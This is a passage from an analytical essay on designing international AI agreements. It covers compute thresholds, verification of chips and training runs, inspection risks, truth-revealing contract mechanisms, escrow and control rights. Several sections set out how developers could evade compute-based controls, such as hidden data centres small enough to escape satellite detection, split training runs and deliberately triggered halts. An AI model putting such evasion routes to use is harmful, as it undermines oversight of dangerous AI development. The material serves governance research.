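They may even do best to sign nothing. Suppose any agreement to halt costs 0.5 to negotiate and adding a contingency costs another 1. The unconditional halt then costs 2.3 in total, the contingent halt costs 2.08, and no agreement costs 2.0.

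Further contingencies are worth less than the first. Suppose the parties add a second proxy, such as a sudden rise in test scores, and halt when either one passes its threshold. If that raises the share of surprises they catch from 80% to 90% and the rate of false alarms from 10% to 15%, the expected loss falls by only 0.11, to 0.47. A short list of triggers may therefore be sensible even when the drafters could easily think of more.

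The clause's expected cost also depends on the accuracy of the proxy. If the clause catches only half of all surprises, its expected cost is 1.18. If it catches 19%, the cost is 1.8, the same as for the unconditional halt. Below that, the unconditional halt is better even if the contingent clause is free to write and check.

### Checking chips and training runs

Much of the contracting cost of a compute clause comes from checking compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for doing so. Inspectors have to track new chips, watch what known chips are doing, and find any chips a country has hidden.

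New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre that its owner has declared.

Inspectors could install cameras in a declared data centre, measure its power supply and rerun a sample of the work the operator reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which the operator logs its chips' activity, proves that the log is correct, and shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a prohibited run.

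Ruling out a banned run can require an operator to account for most of its chip time. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 useful operations a second under good conditions, so 10^24 operations take about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 1,000 of these chips has 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days, and its operator must account for about 61% of them to show that too few remain for a banned run. Over a year, the share rises to about 97%, because the operator could spread the run over many months.

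Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model across many groups requires moving much more data between them than answering users' questions in text does. Slow connections would therefore let an existing model stay in service but prevent the groups from training a new one together efficiently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this option as especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need access to the building.

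Hidden chips are the hardest part. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the rate assumed above, they would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP.

A cheat would use more than 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. One program for finding data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

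These smaller sites could break the ban. A thousand H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and a hundred could do it in under four months. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP, which would take a thousand H100s more than 30 years. A lower ceiling catches more of the dangerous training but is much harder to police, an example of the trade-off Finke describes between accuracy and verifiability.

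Sales records help narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is a small share of the total but still enough for many hidden sites of a thousand chips each.

Inspectors' salaries and equipment are probably not the main expense. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) notes that for arms control in general, such budgets are typically negligible compared with the costs of arming and conflict. With AI, research and lost services may cost more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the vast majority of the methods it surveys need years of development. Under MIRI's draft, a facility must shut down if inspectors cannot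 verify what its chips are doing. A shutdown could interrupt civilian services, because the same AI chips can serve a hospital and an army. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) observes that countries that limit a military technology do not want to lose its valuable civilian uses.

### Inspection as a security risk

The greatest drawback of inspections may be what the inspectors learn. Coe and Vaynman ask why countries so rarely agree to limit their weapons when an arms race leaves both sides poorer. A country can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect it, so they argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why these agreements are rare. But the inspectors may also discover weak points, targets or people they can recruit as spies. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating without endangering the inspected country, and sometimes no level of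 inspection does both.

In their formal model, one country may secretly arm and another watches it. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that each attempt to arm costs 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success, and that success is worth 5. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the other country finds out, the cheat loses the benefits of the agreement, which are worth 2. A successful attempt always becomes known, and the other country's intelligence services detect 20% of failed attempts. Cheating therefore ends the agreement with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. The expected loss is 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, which is less than the expected gain of 0.9, so the country does better by cheating.

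Now suppose inspectors would detect 60% of the failed attempts. The chance that cheating ends the agreement rises to 68% and the expected loss to 1.36, which is enough to deter cheating. But the watching country also learns from the inspections where to strike. If keeping the agreement is worth 5 to that country, and what it has learned raises the value of an attack from 4 to 6, it will attack. The inspected country foresees this and refuses to admit the inspectors.

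Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of global arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War even though it had no weapons programme to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered only large warships, which countries could count reliably through espionage.

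The largest data centres resemble those warships because a rival can find them by satellite without permission. But to learn what the chips inside are computing, the rival needs someone in the building or equipment that both sides trust. MIRI's draft makes this problem worse in one respect. It requires countries to gather their chips into monitored facilities, and as a last resort it permits narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. A complete register would be very useful to anyone planning such an attack.

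The draft has some protections, such as letting inspectors read training data only under supervision at a secure site, but these do not hide the building. A country might accept that risk if it feared a rival's superintelligence more than an air strike. Coe and Vaynman found Cold War agreements with inspections in the rare cases where both sides judged the danger fairly mild. Where the parties judge it severe, they may have to choose a cruder proxy that each can check from outside, such as the number of large data centres, and accept that it will miss more surprises.

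### Training below the threshold

Even a proxy that inspectors can check perfectly may become less accurate over time. Scher and colleagues point out that the same amount of compute yields a more capable model as algorithms and data improve. If the compute needed for a particular ability falls by two-thirds each year, in line with estimates of past progress, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. Early in the third year, a developer could train a model with that ability while complying with the draft's ceiling.

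Gaming makes compute and ability diverge faster. Before the agreement, a developer that wants a better model divides its budget between chips and the search for better methods according to which improves the model more. After the agreement, exceeding the compute threshold brings a halt or a penalty, but improving methods does not, so the developer moves money and researchers into methods. The parties chose compute because it had risen with ability in the past, when nobody had a reason to separate the two. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

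A developer can get around a compute limit without breaking it. It can divide one large run into several small ones, put more effort into post-training, use an existing model to write training data for the next, or let the finished model compute for longer on each question. Drafters can block some of these routes. The AI Act's recitals count the compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic training data, and MIRI's draft restricts research into more efficient training and into training across many sites. But enforcing a ban on research requires proving what scientists are working on and what they have understood. These facts are far harder to prove than the number of chips in a building, and the parties chose a proxy to avoid having to prove facts of this kind.

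If such changes cut the share of surprises that the proxy catches by a third each year, the share would fall from 80% to 24% after three years and 16% after four. An unconditional halt becomes better than the contingent clause once the share drops below 19%. MIRI's draft provides for a review conference every three years. By the first one, the expected loss from a contingent clause with this proxy would have risen from 0.58 to 1.71.

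A country can also game a contingent clause by triggering it on purpose. Suppose every party must halt when any of them trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A country that has fallen behind could train a useless model just past the threshold to stop its rivals. The run would take about 2.8 million chip-hours, or less than $6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The parties could exempt useless models, but then somebody would have to judge what a model can do.

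### Who moves the threshold

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that the parties can update them. In the example, a revision at the end of the third year that restored the proxy's original accuracy would bring the expected cost back down from 1.71 to 0.58.

Both MIRI's draft agreement and the AI Act allow their thresholds to be changed. Under the draft, the coalition's technical body updates the thresholds, partly based on its own tests of new models. The body's Director-General can make emergency changes that last up to thirty days. Keeping them longer requires the unanimous approval of an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. In the European Union, the Commission can amend the threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects.

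Whoever updates a threshold needs to know how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, but a developer that has just found a better method may be the only one who knows. Suppose one country discovers how to achieve with 10^23 FLOP what used to take 10^24. It has the best evidence for lowering the ceiling, but it also gains the most if the ceiling stays the same. If the Director-General suspects this and lowers the ceiling, that country can withhold its approval without breaking any rule, and the old ceiling applies again after thirty days.

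The parties could remove the need for approval by writing into the agreement that the threshold falls by a fixed fraction each year. This schedule can keep up with steady progress if they guess the rate correctly, but not with a sudden jump, which is the event the clause was written for.

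## Mechanisms that make the parties report the truth

Parties resort to a proxy because an outsider cannot see the capability itself. If both parties can see it, they can instead make the contract depend on what they report about it, and set the payments so that neither gains by lying. These rules are called a message mechanism. The enforcer needs to know what each party reported and chose, but not whether the reports were true.

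Mechanisms that make the parties report the truth are the strongest theoretical challenge to the claim that parties cannot contract on unverifiable facts. In *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Moore and Repullo (1988) proved that if the parties can pay each other in money or some other divisible good, a mechanism of at most three stages can enforce almost any rule they want. In a paper with Hart from the same year, Moore was far less hopeful about elaborate contracts, mainly because that paper allows the parties to renegotiate.

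### A buyer, a seller and a fine of 9

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, work through an example that Hart and Moore devised. A good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low, and costs nothing to make. Both parties know the quality, but no court can check it. They want the buyer to pay exactly what the good is worth, so they sign a contract with these rules:

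1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he says "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he says "low" and the seller accepts this, he pays 10 and the game ends.
3. If the seller challenges him, he pays a fine of 9 to a third party, and the seller then offers him the good for 6.
4. If he takes the offer, the seller receives the 6 and the fine of 9. If he refuses, the seller also pays 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

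| What happens | Good worth 14: buyer, seller | Good worth 10: buyer, seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "high" | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| Buyer says "low", no challenge | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Challenge, buyer takes the offer | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| Challenge, buyer refuses the offer | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

Once the buyer has paid the fine, accepting the offer at 6 gives him the value of the good minus 6, and refusing gives him half the value. Accepting is better for him only if the good is worth more than 12, so his choice reveals the quality.

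Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer says "low". If the seller challenges, the buyer takes the offer, because 8 is better than 7. The seller ends with 15 instead of 10, so she challenges. The buyer foresees that he will end with −1 if he lies and 0 if he tells the truth, so he says "high". If the good is worth 10, the buyer would refuse the offer after a challenge, which would leave the seller with −4, so she accepts his honest "low". In both cases the buyer tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

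This outcome is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each party's plan is its best reply at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. A lying buyer might threaten to refuse the offer to deter the seller from challenging. In this theory the threat is not credible, because carrying it out would leave him 1 worse off.

### Two countries and a capability threshold

The same design can enforce a halt. Suppose the leading country has promised to switch off its newest model for a year if the model has crossed a capability threshold, and both the leader and its partner know whether it has. Say a year's use of the model is worth 14 to the leader if the model has crossed the threshold and 10 if it has not (all numbers here are invented). Running a model that has crossed does 20 of damage to the partner. The partner also gains 3 in trade whenever the leader's model is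 off, so it has a reason to claim falsely that the model has crossed.

The leader declares whether the model has crossed. If it says yes, it switches the model off. If it says no and the partner accepts this, the model runs. If the partner challenges, the leader forfeits 9 and must then either pay the partner 12 to run the model or switch it off. If the leader runs the model, the challenge succeeds and the partner receives the 9. If the leader switches it off, the challenge fails, the partner also forfeits 9, and a third party keeps both sums.

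A leader whose model has crossed will pay 12 for something worth 14, which shows that it lied. It ends with 14 − 12 − 9 = −7, when honesty would have given it 0. A leader whose model has not crossed won't pay 12 for something worth 10, so a partner that challenges falsely ends with 3 − 9 = −6, when silence would have given it 0. The leader therefore tells the truth, and the partner challenges only lies. Inspectors check only whether the model is running, and nobody has to prove to an outsider what it can do.

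The mechanism works only if the leader would choose differently in the two cases. If a year's use were worth 12 whether or not the model had crossed, the leader would make the same choice either way, whatever the fee. Unlike the buyer's test, this test also leaves a dangerous model running after a successful challenge. The parties could shorten the test to a tenth of a year and charge a tenth of the fee, but the leader would then lose only 0.2 by making the wrong choice. A government angry at the accusation could easily accept that loss.

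### Contracts about payoffs

Both examples assume that the parties can describe the good or the threshold when they sign. Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that this description is often unnecessary. The parties in the standard models foresee their possible payoffs, so they can write a contract about payoffs alone and fill in the physical details once they know them.

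Two governments might be unable to define the AI system they fear, but still foresee that some discovery could make joint restraint very valuable to both. They could agree in advance how to share that gain. After the discovery, one government would list the measures then available and how much each measure was worth to both sides, and the other could challenge the list.

The challenger again tests the claim by offering a choice. Suppose the first government claims that a measure is worth 10 to it when it is really worth 14. The second government can offer it 11 in cash to give up the measure. The first government prefers to keep the measure, which exposes the lie. In Maskin and Tirole's version, the challenged party pays a large penalty to the challenger, and a challenger whose challenge fails pays twice that sum to a third party. They also show that the parties can usually avoid the full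 list. One side proposes a single action, and the other either accepts it or pays a small fee to start the longer procedure.

Maskin and Tirole conclude that the difficulty of describing events in advance does not prevent an optimal contract, given some assumptions. Both parties must learn the state of the world afterwards and must have started with the same beliefs about its likelihood. A court must be able to check whether a proposed action is feasible. The parties must also be able to commit not to renegotiate, although Maskin and Tirole later relax this assumption for parties who dislike risk.

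These mechanisms also assume that the facts to be revealed affect what the parties would choose. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, a worker makes a widget that turns out blue if he worked hard and red if he shirked. Nobody cares about the colour for its own sake, so no offer can make a party reveal it, and a contract that rewards blue widgets has to mention colour from the start. Similarly, whether a developer ran its safety tests last spring may not change what anyone would choose today. If it doesn't, a game of challenges will not reveal the answer, so the parties must name the tests in the agreement and have an auditor check them.

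Shared beliefs are a strong assumption for AI, since governments disagree widely about how bad a missed surprise would be. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that their result would survive such disagreement. They are criticizing a theory that assumes parties are rational enough to calculate every payoff but unable to write a contract that uses the calculation. They do not claim that anyone uses these mechanisms in practice. Moore and Repullo likewise say their most general mechanisms are meant "to demonstrate what is possible, not what is realistic".

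### Settling to avoid the fine

All these mechanisms deter lies with the threat of wasting money, and the parties have a reason to prevent that waste. In the buyer–seller game, suppose the good is worth 14, the buyer lies, the seller challenges him, and he refuses the offer. The third party is then due 18 in fines. If the buyer and seller can cancel the contract before the fines are paid, and they split the 18 equally, each ends with −2 + 9 = 7.

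The buyer now prefers to refuse the offer, because 7 is better than −1. The seller expects only 7 from a challenge, less than the 10 she gets by accepting the lie, so she does not challenge. The buyer can therefore say "low" about a good worth 14 and keep the gain of 4.

Ilya Segal and, separately, Hart and Moore showed in 1999 that renegotiation can badly damage contracts when there are many possible goods to trade. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore 1999) is partly a reply to Maskin and Tirole. In Hart and Moore's model, a buyer wants one "special" widget out of many, and nobody knows in advance which it will be. The seller can invest to raise the chance that the special widget will be cheap to produce. If the parties can commit not to renegotiate, a contract gives the seller almost exactly the right incentive to invest. If they cannot, and there are very many widgets,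 the best contract does hardly better than no contract.

Suppose there are ten widgets. The special one costs either 0 or 10, and the nine ordinary ones cost 1 through 9. If the special widget is cheap, the ten costs run from 0 to 9, and if it is expensive, they run from 1 to 10. To someone who cannot tell which widget is special, the two lists look nearly identical, because each cost in the second is only 1 higher than its counterpart in the first. With a thousand widgets spread over the same range, the difference falls to 0.01. Since the parties will renegotiate and trade the special widget regardless of the contract, the contract can pay the seller very little extra for having made it cheap.

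An AI agreement also has many possible "widgets". After a surprise, governments might restrict training, deployment, chip sales, model weights or research, each in many versions, and a court could not tell which of them mattered. This is a reason to avoid a contract that tries to make the parties reveal which measure on a long list is right. The objection is weaker when the parties have already agreed on one measure, such as a halt, and dispute only whether the threshold has been crossed.

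Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties could stop themselves from renegotiating. They could register the contract publicly and play the game in front of an arbitrator. They could also add a clause that lets a party that produces evidence of a second contract collect a large penalty from the other. Each party to a secret settlement would then gain by informing on the other.

For parties who dislike risk, Maskin and Tirole propose making the size of the fine random and paying it to the other party instead of a third party. The right lottery is worth nothing to the party that receives it but is very unpleasant for the party that pays. This would be a strange clause to ask a parliament to approve, because a country that lost a challenge might owe or collect an enormous sum, depending on a random draw.

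### Small doubts about what the other side knows

Aghion and colleagues challenge a different assumption, which is that the quality of the good is common knowledge. Moore and Repullo's result requires that both parties know the quality, that each knows the other knows it, and so on. Suppose instead that high and low quality are equally likely, and that each party has a small chance of misjudging which one it is. The buyer is wrong once in 10,000 times and the seller once in 100.

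Suppose the seller knows that the buyer always tells the truth. If she sees a sign of high quality but he says "low", one of them has misread the quality, and the mistake is about 200 times as likely to be hers. She therefore concludes with 99.5% confidence that the good is worth only 10, and she doesn't challenge him. The buyer can predict this, and lying is safer for him the more honest she believes him to be, so he says "low" even when he has seen that the quality is high.

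Aghion and colleagues prove that, with this pattern of errors, no equilibrium of the game comes close to truthful reporting, even as the errors become vanishingly rare. With another pattern of errors, the buyer can report "low" every time without the seller ever challenging him. If she did, he would take the challenge as a sign that she had seen low quality, and would refuse the offer. His threat to refuse is therefore credible, and it deters her from challenging him even when he lies.

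They extend the second result to every mechanism that proceeds in stages, for any rule that lacks a property called Maskin monotonicity. A rule has this property if, whenever it picks an outcome in one state of the world, it also picks that outcome in any other state where no party ranks it lower against the alternatives. The pricing rule lacks this property. It picks a sale at 10 when quality is low. When quality is high, the buyer likes that outcome even more and the seller likes it just as well, yet the rule raises the price to 14.

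A rule that makes the leader pay more as its model becomes more valuable fails in the same way, because only the payer's preferences change. The halt in the two-country example avoids this problem because the partner's preferences change too. If the leader's model has crossed, the partner would pay 5 to have it switched off and would refuse 10 to let it run. If the model has not crossed, the partner would accept the 10 and would not pay the 5. The general theorem therefore does not rule out a robust mechanism for a halt.

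The mechanism described above is still fragile. The leader knows its own model best, so a partner that trusts the leader's denials will discount its own evidence, and the leader can exploit that trust. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England staff paper, objects that Aghion and colleagues allow too many kinds of doubt, since each party typically knows its own preferences better than anyone else. That seems a fair objection to the case where the buyer treats a challenge as information about what the good is worth to him. It is a weaker defense of truthful reporting in the first case, where the buyer already knows his own valuation far better than the seller does.

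### What people do in the laboratory

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which people played buyer and seller under a Moore–Repullo mechanism. In one setting they knew the good's value exactly, and in another they were slightly uncertain about it. The mechanism failed to produce truthful reports in a substantial number of cases even when the players had perfect information.

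In the buyer–seller table, a buyer who lies about a good worth 14 gains 4 if the seller doesn't challenge him and loses 1 if she does. He therefore does better by lying unless he thinks the chance of a challenge is at least 80%. If the seller challenges and he refuses the offer out of spite, he gives up 1 and she ends with −2 instead of 15. She should challenge only if the chance of this is below 5/17, or about 29%. A few spiteful buyers can therefore deter sellers from challenging, which makes lying safe.

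Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found this kind of retaliation in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*. Their mechanisms imposed large fines for lying and for improper use of arbitration, and the fines led people to retaliate even against legitimate challenges. Adding reciprocity (a taste for repaying kindness and unkindness) to the theory explained the pattern and helped them design a more robust mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling. The problem therefore seems to lie in mechanisms that depend on large fines rather than in message mechanisms generally.

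Governments can hire people to work through the moves of such a game, so they may make fewer simple mistakes than laboratory players. But they may be no less prone to retaliate, because a leader who paid a fine after a rival's accusation would face pressure at home to make the rival pay too.

### What escrow and bonds can supply

For an AI agreement, the mechanism needs a fact that both parties know, a fine that someone can collect, and parties that cannot avoid the fine by settling. Escrow helps most with collection. Each party deposits the fine with a neutral holder when it signs, and the holder pays it out according to the parties' reports and choices. A bond is a promise to pay if the signer loses, and a company can have an insurer guarantee it. If no deposit or guarantor backs a government's bond, someone still has to enforce the government's promise to pay.

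The deposit would have to be large because the partner will not always know enough to challenge. The table uses the numbers from the two-country example to compare three sizes of fine.

| Fine | Chance of a challenge needed to deter a lie | Confidence the partner needs before it challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 67% | 22% |
| 16 | 50% | 32% |
| 128 | 10% | 47% |

If the partner would detect and challenge only one lie in ten, the fine must be 128, about nine times the value of a year's use of the model. Such a large fine also makes the partner more cautious, since it needs almost even odds of being right before it challenges. It also makes spite very effective, because a leader caught lying could switch its model off instead of paying to run it. The leader would then lose 2 and the partner 245.

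Small fines have a different weakness when the parties are rivals, who may want to harm each other. With a fine of 9, the partner loses 6 by making a false challenge and the leader loses 19. The partner would therefore challenge an honest leader if it valued a one-unit loss to the leader more than about a third as much as a one-unit gain to itself. With a fine of 128, it would have to value the leader's loss more than nine-tenths as much.

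Escrow cannot make a private fact known to both sides, so as long as only the developer knows that its model has improved, nobody can challenge it with confidence. The mechanism therefore works best when the partner knows the fact but cannot prove it. Perhaps the partner's own laboratory has built a similar model, or the partner learned the fact from an intelligence source it cannot reveal. More signatories help a little. Moore and Repullo show that with three or more parties, it is enough for one other party to know each party's preferences, so any signatory with good information could bring the challenge.

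Escrow can prevent settlements only if the holder ignores the parties when they jointly ask for their money back. Otherwise the partner can use a false challenge as blackmail. Suppose the leader's model has not crossed and the partner challenges anyway. If the game runs its course, the leader ends with −9 and the partner with −6. If they cancel the challenge, the leader runs its model for 10 and neither pays a fine, so together they are 25 better off. If they split that gain equally, the partner ends with −6 + 12.5 = 6.5, more than the 0 it would get by not challenging. A larger fine does not help, because it increases both parties' losses by the same amount and the partner still ends with 6.5.

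The contract should therefore forbid the partner to withdraw a challenge, and forfeited deposits should go to a recipient with a legal right to them, such as a fund shared by the other signatories. That recipient would object to any refund. Because it would also profit from failed challenges, it should have no part in bringing them. Two companies could write these terms into a contract under one country's law, along with Maskin and Tirole's penalty for secret side agreements. A court could enforce the contract without knowing anything about AI capabilities.

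Two great powers would find this much harder. Their deposits would need a holder that neither could pressure, in a country that both trusted not to freeze them. No single authority could void a side agreement between the two powers, and they could hide one in a trade deal or a vote on another issue.

The deposit also has a fixed size, so it may be too small to deter lying after an unexpectedly large jump in capability. Suppose a breakthrough makes a year's use of the model worth 140 to the leader instead of 14. Even if the partner were certain to challenge, a lying leader would end with 140 − 12 = 128 before the fine. A deposit of 128 would only just cancel that gain, and a deposit of 9 would leave the leader with 119. Escrow can therefore deter lies about jumps of roughly the size the parties expected, but not about much larger ones.

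Message mechanisms are therefore more promising for companies with comparable models and moderate stakes than for countries racing for a decisive lead. When only one party knows the value of the good, Aghion and colleagues turn to outside options instead. In their model, giving the seller such an option, which they interpret as ownership of an asset, can bring investment close to the efficient level, and no contract or mechanism without one can do so.

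## Who decides when the text is silent

A challenge mechanism works best when the parties can name the fact they will report on. If they can't, they can agree in advance on who will decide how to respond to a surprise. Shareholders, for example, routinely elect a board to decide matters such as whether to close a factory, rather than listing the circumstances in which it should close.

The power to decide what a contract leaves unspecified is the residual control right, which Grossman and Hart attached to ownership. Hart says that, as with any other good, some ways of allocating this right are more efficient than others. Tirole describes a decision right as the right to pick a decision from an allowed set. The drafters of an AI agreement can therefore specify both who decides and which decisions are allowed.

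If an agreement settles neither what must be done nor who decides, whoever runs the model keeps the right to decide. For example, a treaty that caps training compute but omits deployment leaves each government free to deploy any model trained below the cap. Drafters sometimes want this. Staiger explains in *Trade Agreements, Incomplete Contracts and Offshoring* (2014) that a fixed rule prevents governments from exploiting each other but suits conditions only on average. Discretion requires no drafting and lets a government respond to conditions that nobody wrote down, but the government can also use it in ways that harm its partners. A developer knows its own model better than anyone, but it would bear only part of the damage from a bad decision.

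### Passing control on a signal

The right to decide can also pass from one party to the other. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) studies a wealthy investor and an entrepreneur with no money. The investor cares only about profit, while the entrepreneur also cares about things like the satisfaction of running the firm. When no contract can align their interests, it can be best to let a verifiable signal determine who has control. Ordinary debt works roughly like this. The entrepreneur runs the firm as long as she makes her payments, and the lender takes over if she defaults.

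The signal need not be accurate. In a model by Yerramilli (2011), control can switch from manager to investor depending on a performance measure, "high" or "low", that the parties see but that imperfectly matches the firm's true condition. But contingent control is not always the best arrangement. A later comment on Aghion and Bolton's paper, also titled *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that their main result needs an additional condition.

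An AI agreement could pass control over a model from the leading country to its partner. In a simple example, the leader gains 2 from training for a year rather than halting. Its partner loses 1 in lost sales if the year is calm and 20 if it is dangerous. Their combined payoff from training is therefore 1 in a calm year and −18 in a dangerous one. One year in ten is dangerous, and a warning signal appears in 80% of dangerous years and 10% of calm ones.

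| Who decides | Calm years | Dangerous years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader (always trains) | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.1 × −18 = −1.80 | −0.90 |
| The partner (always halts) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The leader, or the partner if the signal appears | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.2 × −18 = −0.36 | 0.45 |

An automatic halt on the same signal would also yield 0.45. Passing control does better when both countries can see that an alarm is false. The leader would pay up to 2 to keep training and the partner would accept anything above 1, so they might agree on 1.5. If they make this deal after every false alarm, the total rises to 0.54.

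This changes what makes a good signal. A more sensitive signal might appear in 95% of dangerous years and 40% of calm ones. With an automatic halt, it yields 0.54 − 0.09 = 0.45, the same as the first signal. If the partner takes control instead and lets the leader continue, for a fee, after every false alarm, it yields 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81. The parties can therefore use a crude signal that often gives false alarms, such as any large rise in a test score, as long as it only decides who is in charge. But the leader would pay for permission in 36% of years, and would probably want something in return when it signs.

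The advantage disappears if only the leader can tell a false alarm from a real one. After the first signal, the chance of danger is 8/17 (about 47%). A partner that knows only this would expect to lose about 9.9 by allowing training. The leader would pay at most 2, so the partner refuses.

Bargaining can also correct a missed danger, if the partner notices it while the leader is still in control. The partner would pay up to 20 for a halt and the leader would accept anything above 2, so they might settle on 11. But a leader that can be paid to stop has a reason to create dangers. A government may also value some leads more than any sum its partner could offer, much as Aghion and Bolton's entrepreneur values something besides money.

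Between companies, a court can enforce a transfer of control, for example by ordering a company to seat new directors. Between countries, the model stays on the leader's computers, and the partner has only a legal right to halt it. Finke notes that some proposals would have the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop development by withholding its key. This would make the right physically enforceable, but it would also let any key-holder extort payment even when there is no emergency.

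### Ruling some responses out

The parties may not want either side to choose alone. Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treat a contract as a list of permitted outcomes. The parties commit not to consider anything off the list and bargain freely over what is on it. For example, a concert promoter and a pianist might fix the fee a year ahead and choose the music later.

A long list gives the parties room to adapt, but it also gives them more to bargain over, which can discourage investment. Hart and Moore illustrate this with a buyer who must invest for a seller's input to be worth 20 to him. The seller's cost turns out to be 10 or 16, with equal probability. Both parties see the cost, but no court can verify it.

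A tight contract fixes the price at 10. The two trade only if the cost is 10. The buyer then gains 10, so his average gain before subtracting the investment is 5. A loose contract allows any price from 10 to 16, and they always trade. If the cost is 16, the price is 16 and the buyer gains 4. If the cost is 10, they split the gain equally at a price of 15, and he gains 5. His average gain is 4.5.

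The loose contract creates more value in total, 7 instead of 5, but the buyer gets less of it. If his investment costs 4.8, he won't sign the loose contract. He needs a contract that applies the tight terms at least 60% of the time, even though those terms prevent some trades that would benefit both sides.

In an AI agreement, the buyer might be a country that must rebuild its data centres for inspectors, and the input its partner's promise to halt training in exchange for compensation. If a capability surprise raises the partner's cost of halting from 10 to 16, compensation fixed at 10 is no longer enough to make it halt. Tight terms can thus persuade the first country to rebuild but fail to secure the halt after a surprise.

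Hart and Moore also argue that it is more important to settle price than quality, because the parties' interests are directly opposed over price but partly coincide over quality. In an AI agreement, this suggests settling compensation, chip quotas and the cost of inspections at the start. The design of safeguards can wait, because both sides would rather have safeguards that work. The parties might also commit to a compromise that is never ideal. Bach suits one set of circumstances and Shostakovich the other, so the pianist always plays Mozart. A moderate slowdown after every alarm would be such a compromise.

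The drawback of a list is that it doesn't guarantee any of the outcomes on it, because either party can still refuse to trade. If two countries can't agree on how to respond to a jump in capabilities, each goes on training. They could instead agree in advance that both must stop training if talks deadlock, because inspectors can check that training has stopped without knowing who blocked the talks. But then a country that is behind has a reason to block the talks.

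### What to ask of a tribunal

A third party could break the deadlock by applying a standard the parties left vague, such as "a substantial advance in autonomous research". Trade agreements use many such phrases. Maggi and Staiger (2011) observe in *The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements* that most disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) seem to concern vague provisions or gaps in the agreement, although economists usually treat disputes as a matter of enforcement. They ask how much a tribunal should do when it may be wrong.

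In their model, an importing government chooses between free trade and protection. Protection always benefits the importer and hurts the exporter, but it makes the two better off jointly only in some circumstances. The exporter can complain to a tribunal, which receives an imperfect signal of the joint gain and rules for whichever policy looks better. The best combination of contract and tribunal depends on how often the tribunal errs.

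| The tribunal's information | Best contract | The tribunal's task |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Silent | Fill the gaps |
| Middling | Vague | Interpret the vague terms |
| Poor | Vague or rigid | Enforce only clear obligations |

A well-informed tribunal does most of its good by deterring disputes. The importer will seek unjustified protection only if the chance of a mistaken ruling, multiplied by its gain from protection, exceeds its cost of fighting the case. If the gain is 10 and the case costs 1, a tribunal that errs less than 10% of the time deters the attempt. Gap-filling can then produce the ideal outcome, even with an incomplete contract and fallible judges.

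An unexpected advance in capabilities makes that standard harder to meet. Suppose a country wants to keep training when the agreement's purpose calls for a halt, and a breakthrough has raised its gain from continuing from 10 to 100. The tribunal must now err less than 1% of the time to deter it. METR's incompatible estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that even good evaluators would not be that accurate soon.

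An exporter can also abuse a tribunal's uncertainty by complaining about justified protection. Similarly, a country that has fallen behind in AI could file a complaint against harmless training, hoping the tribunal will stop it by mistake.

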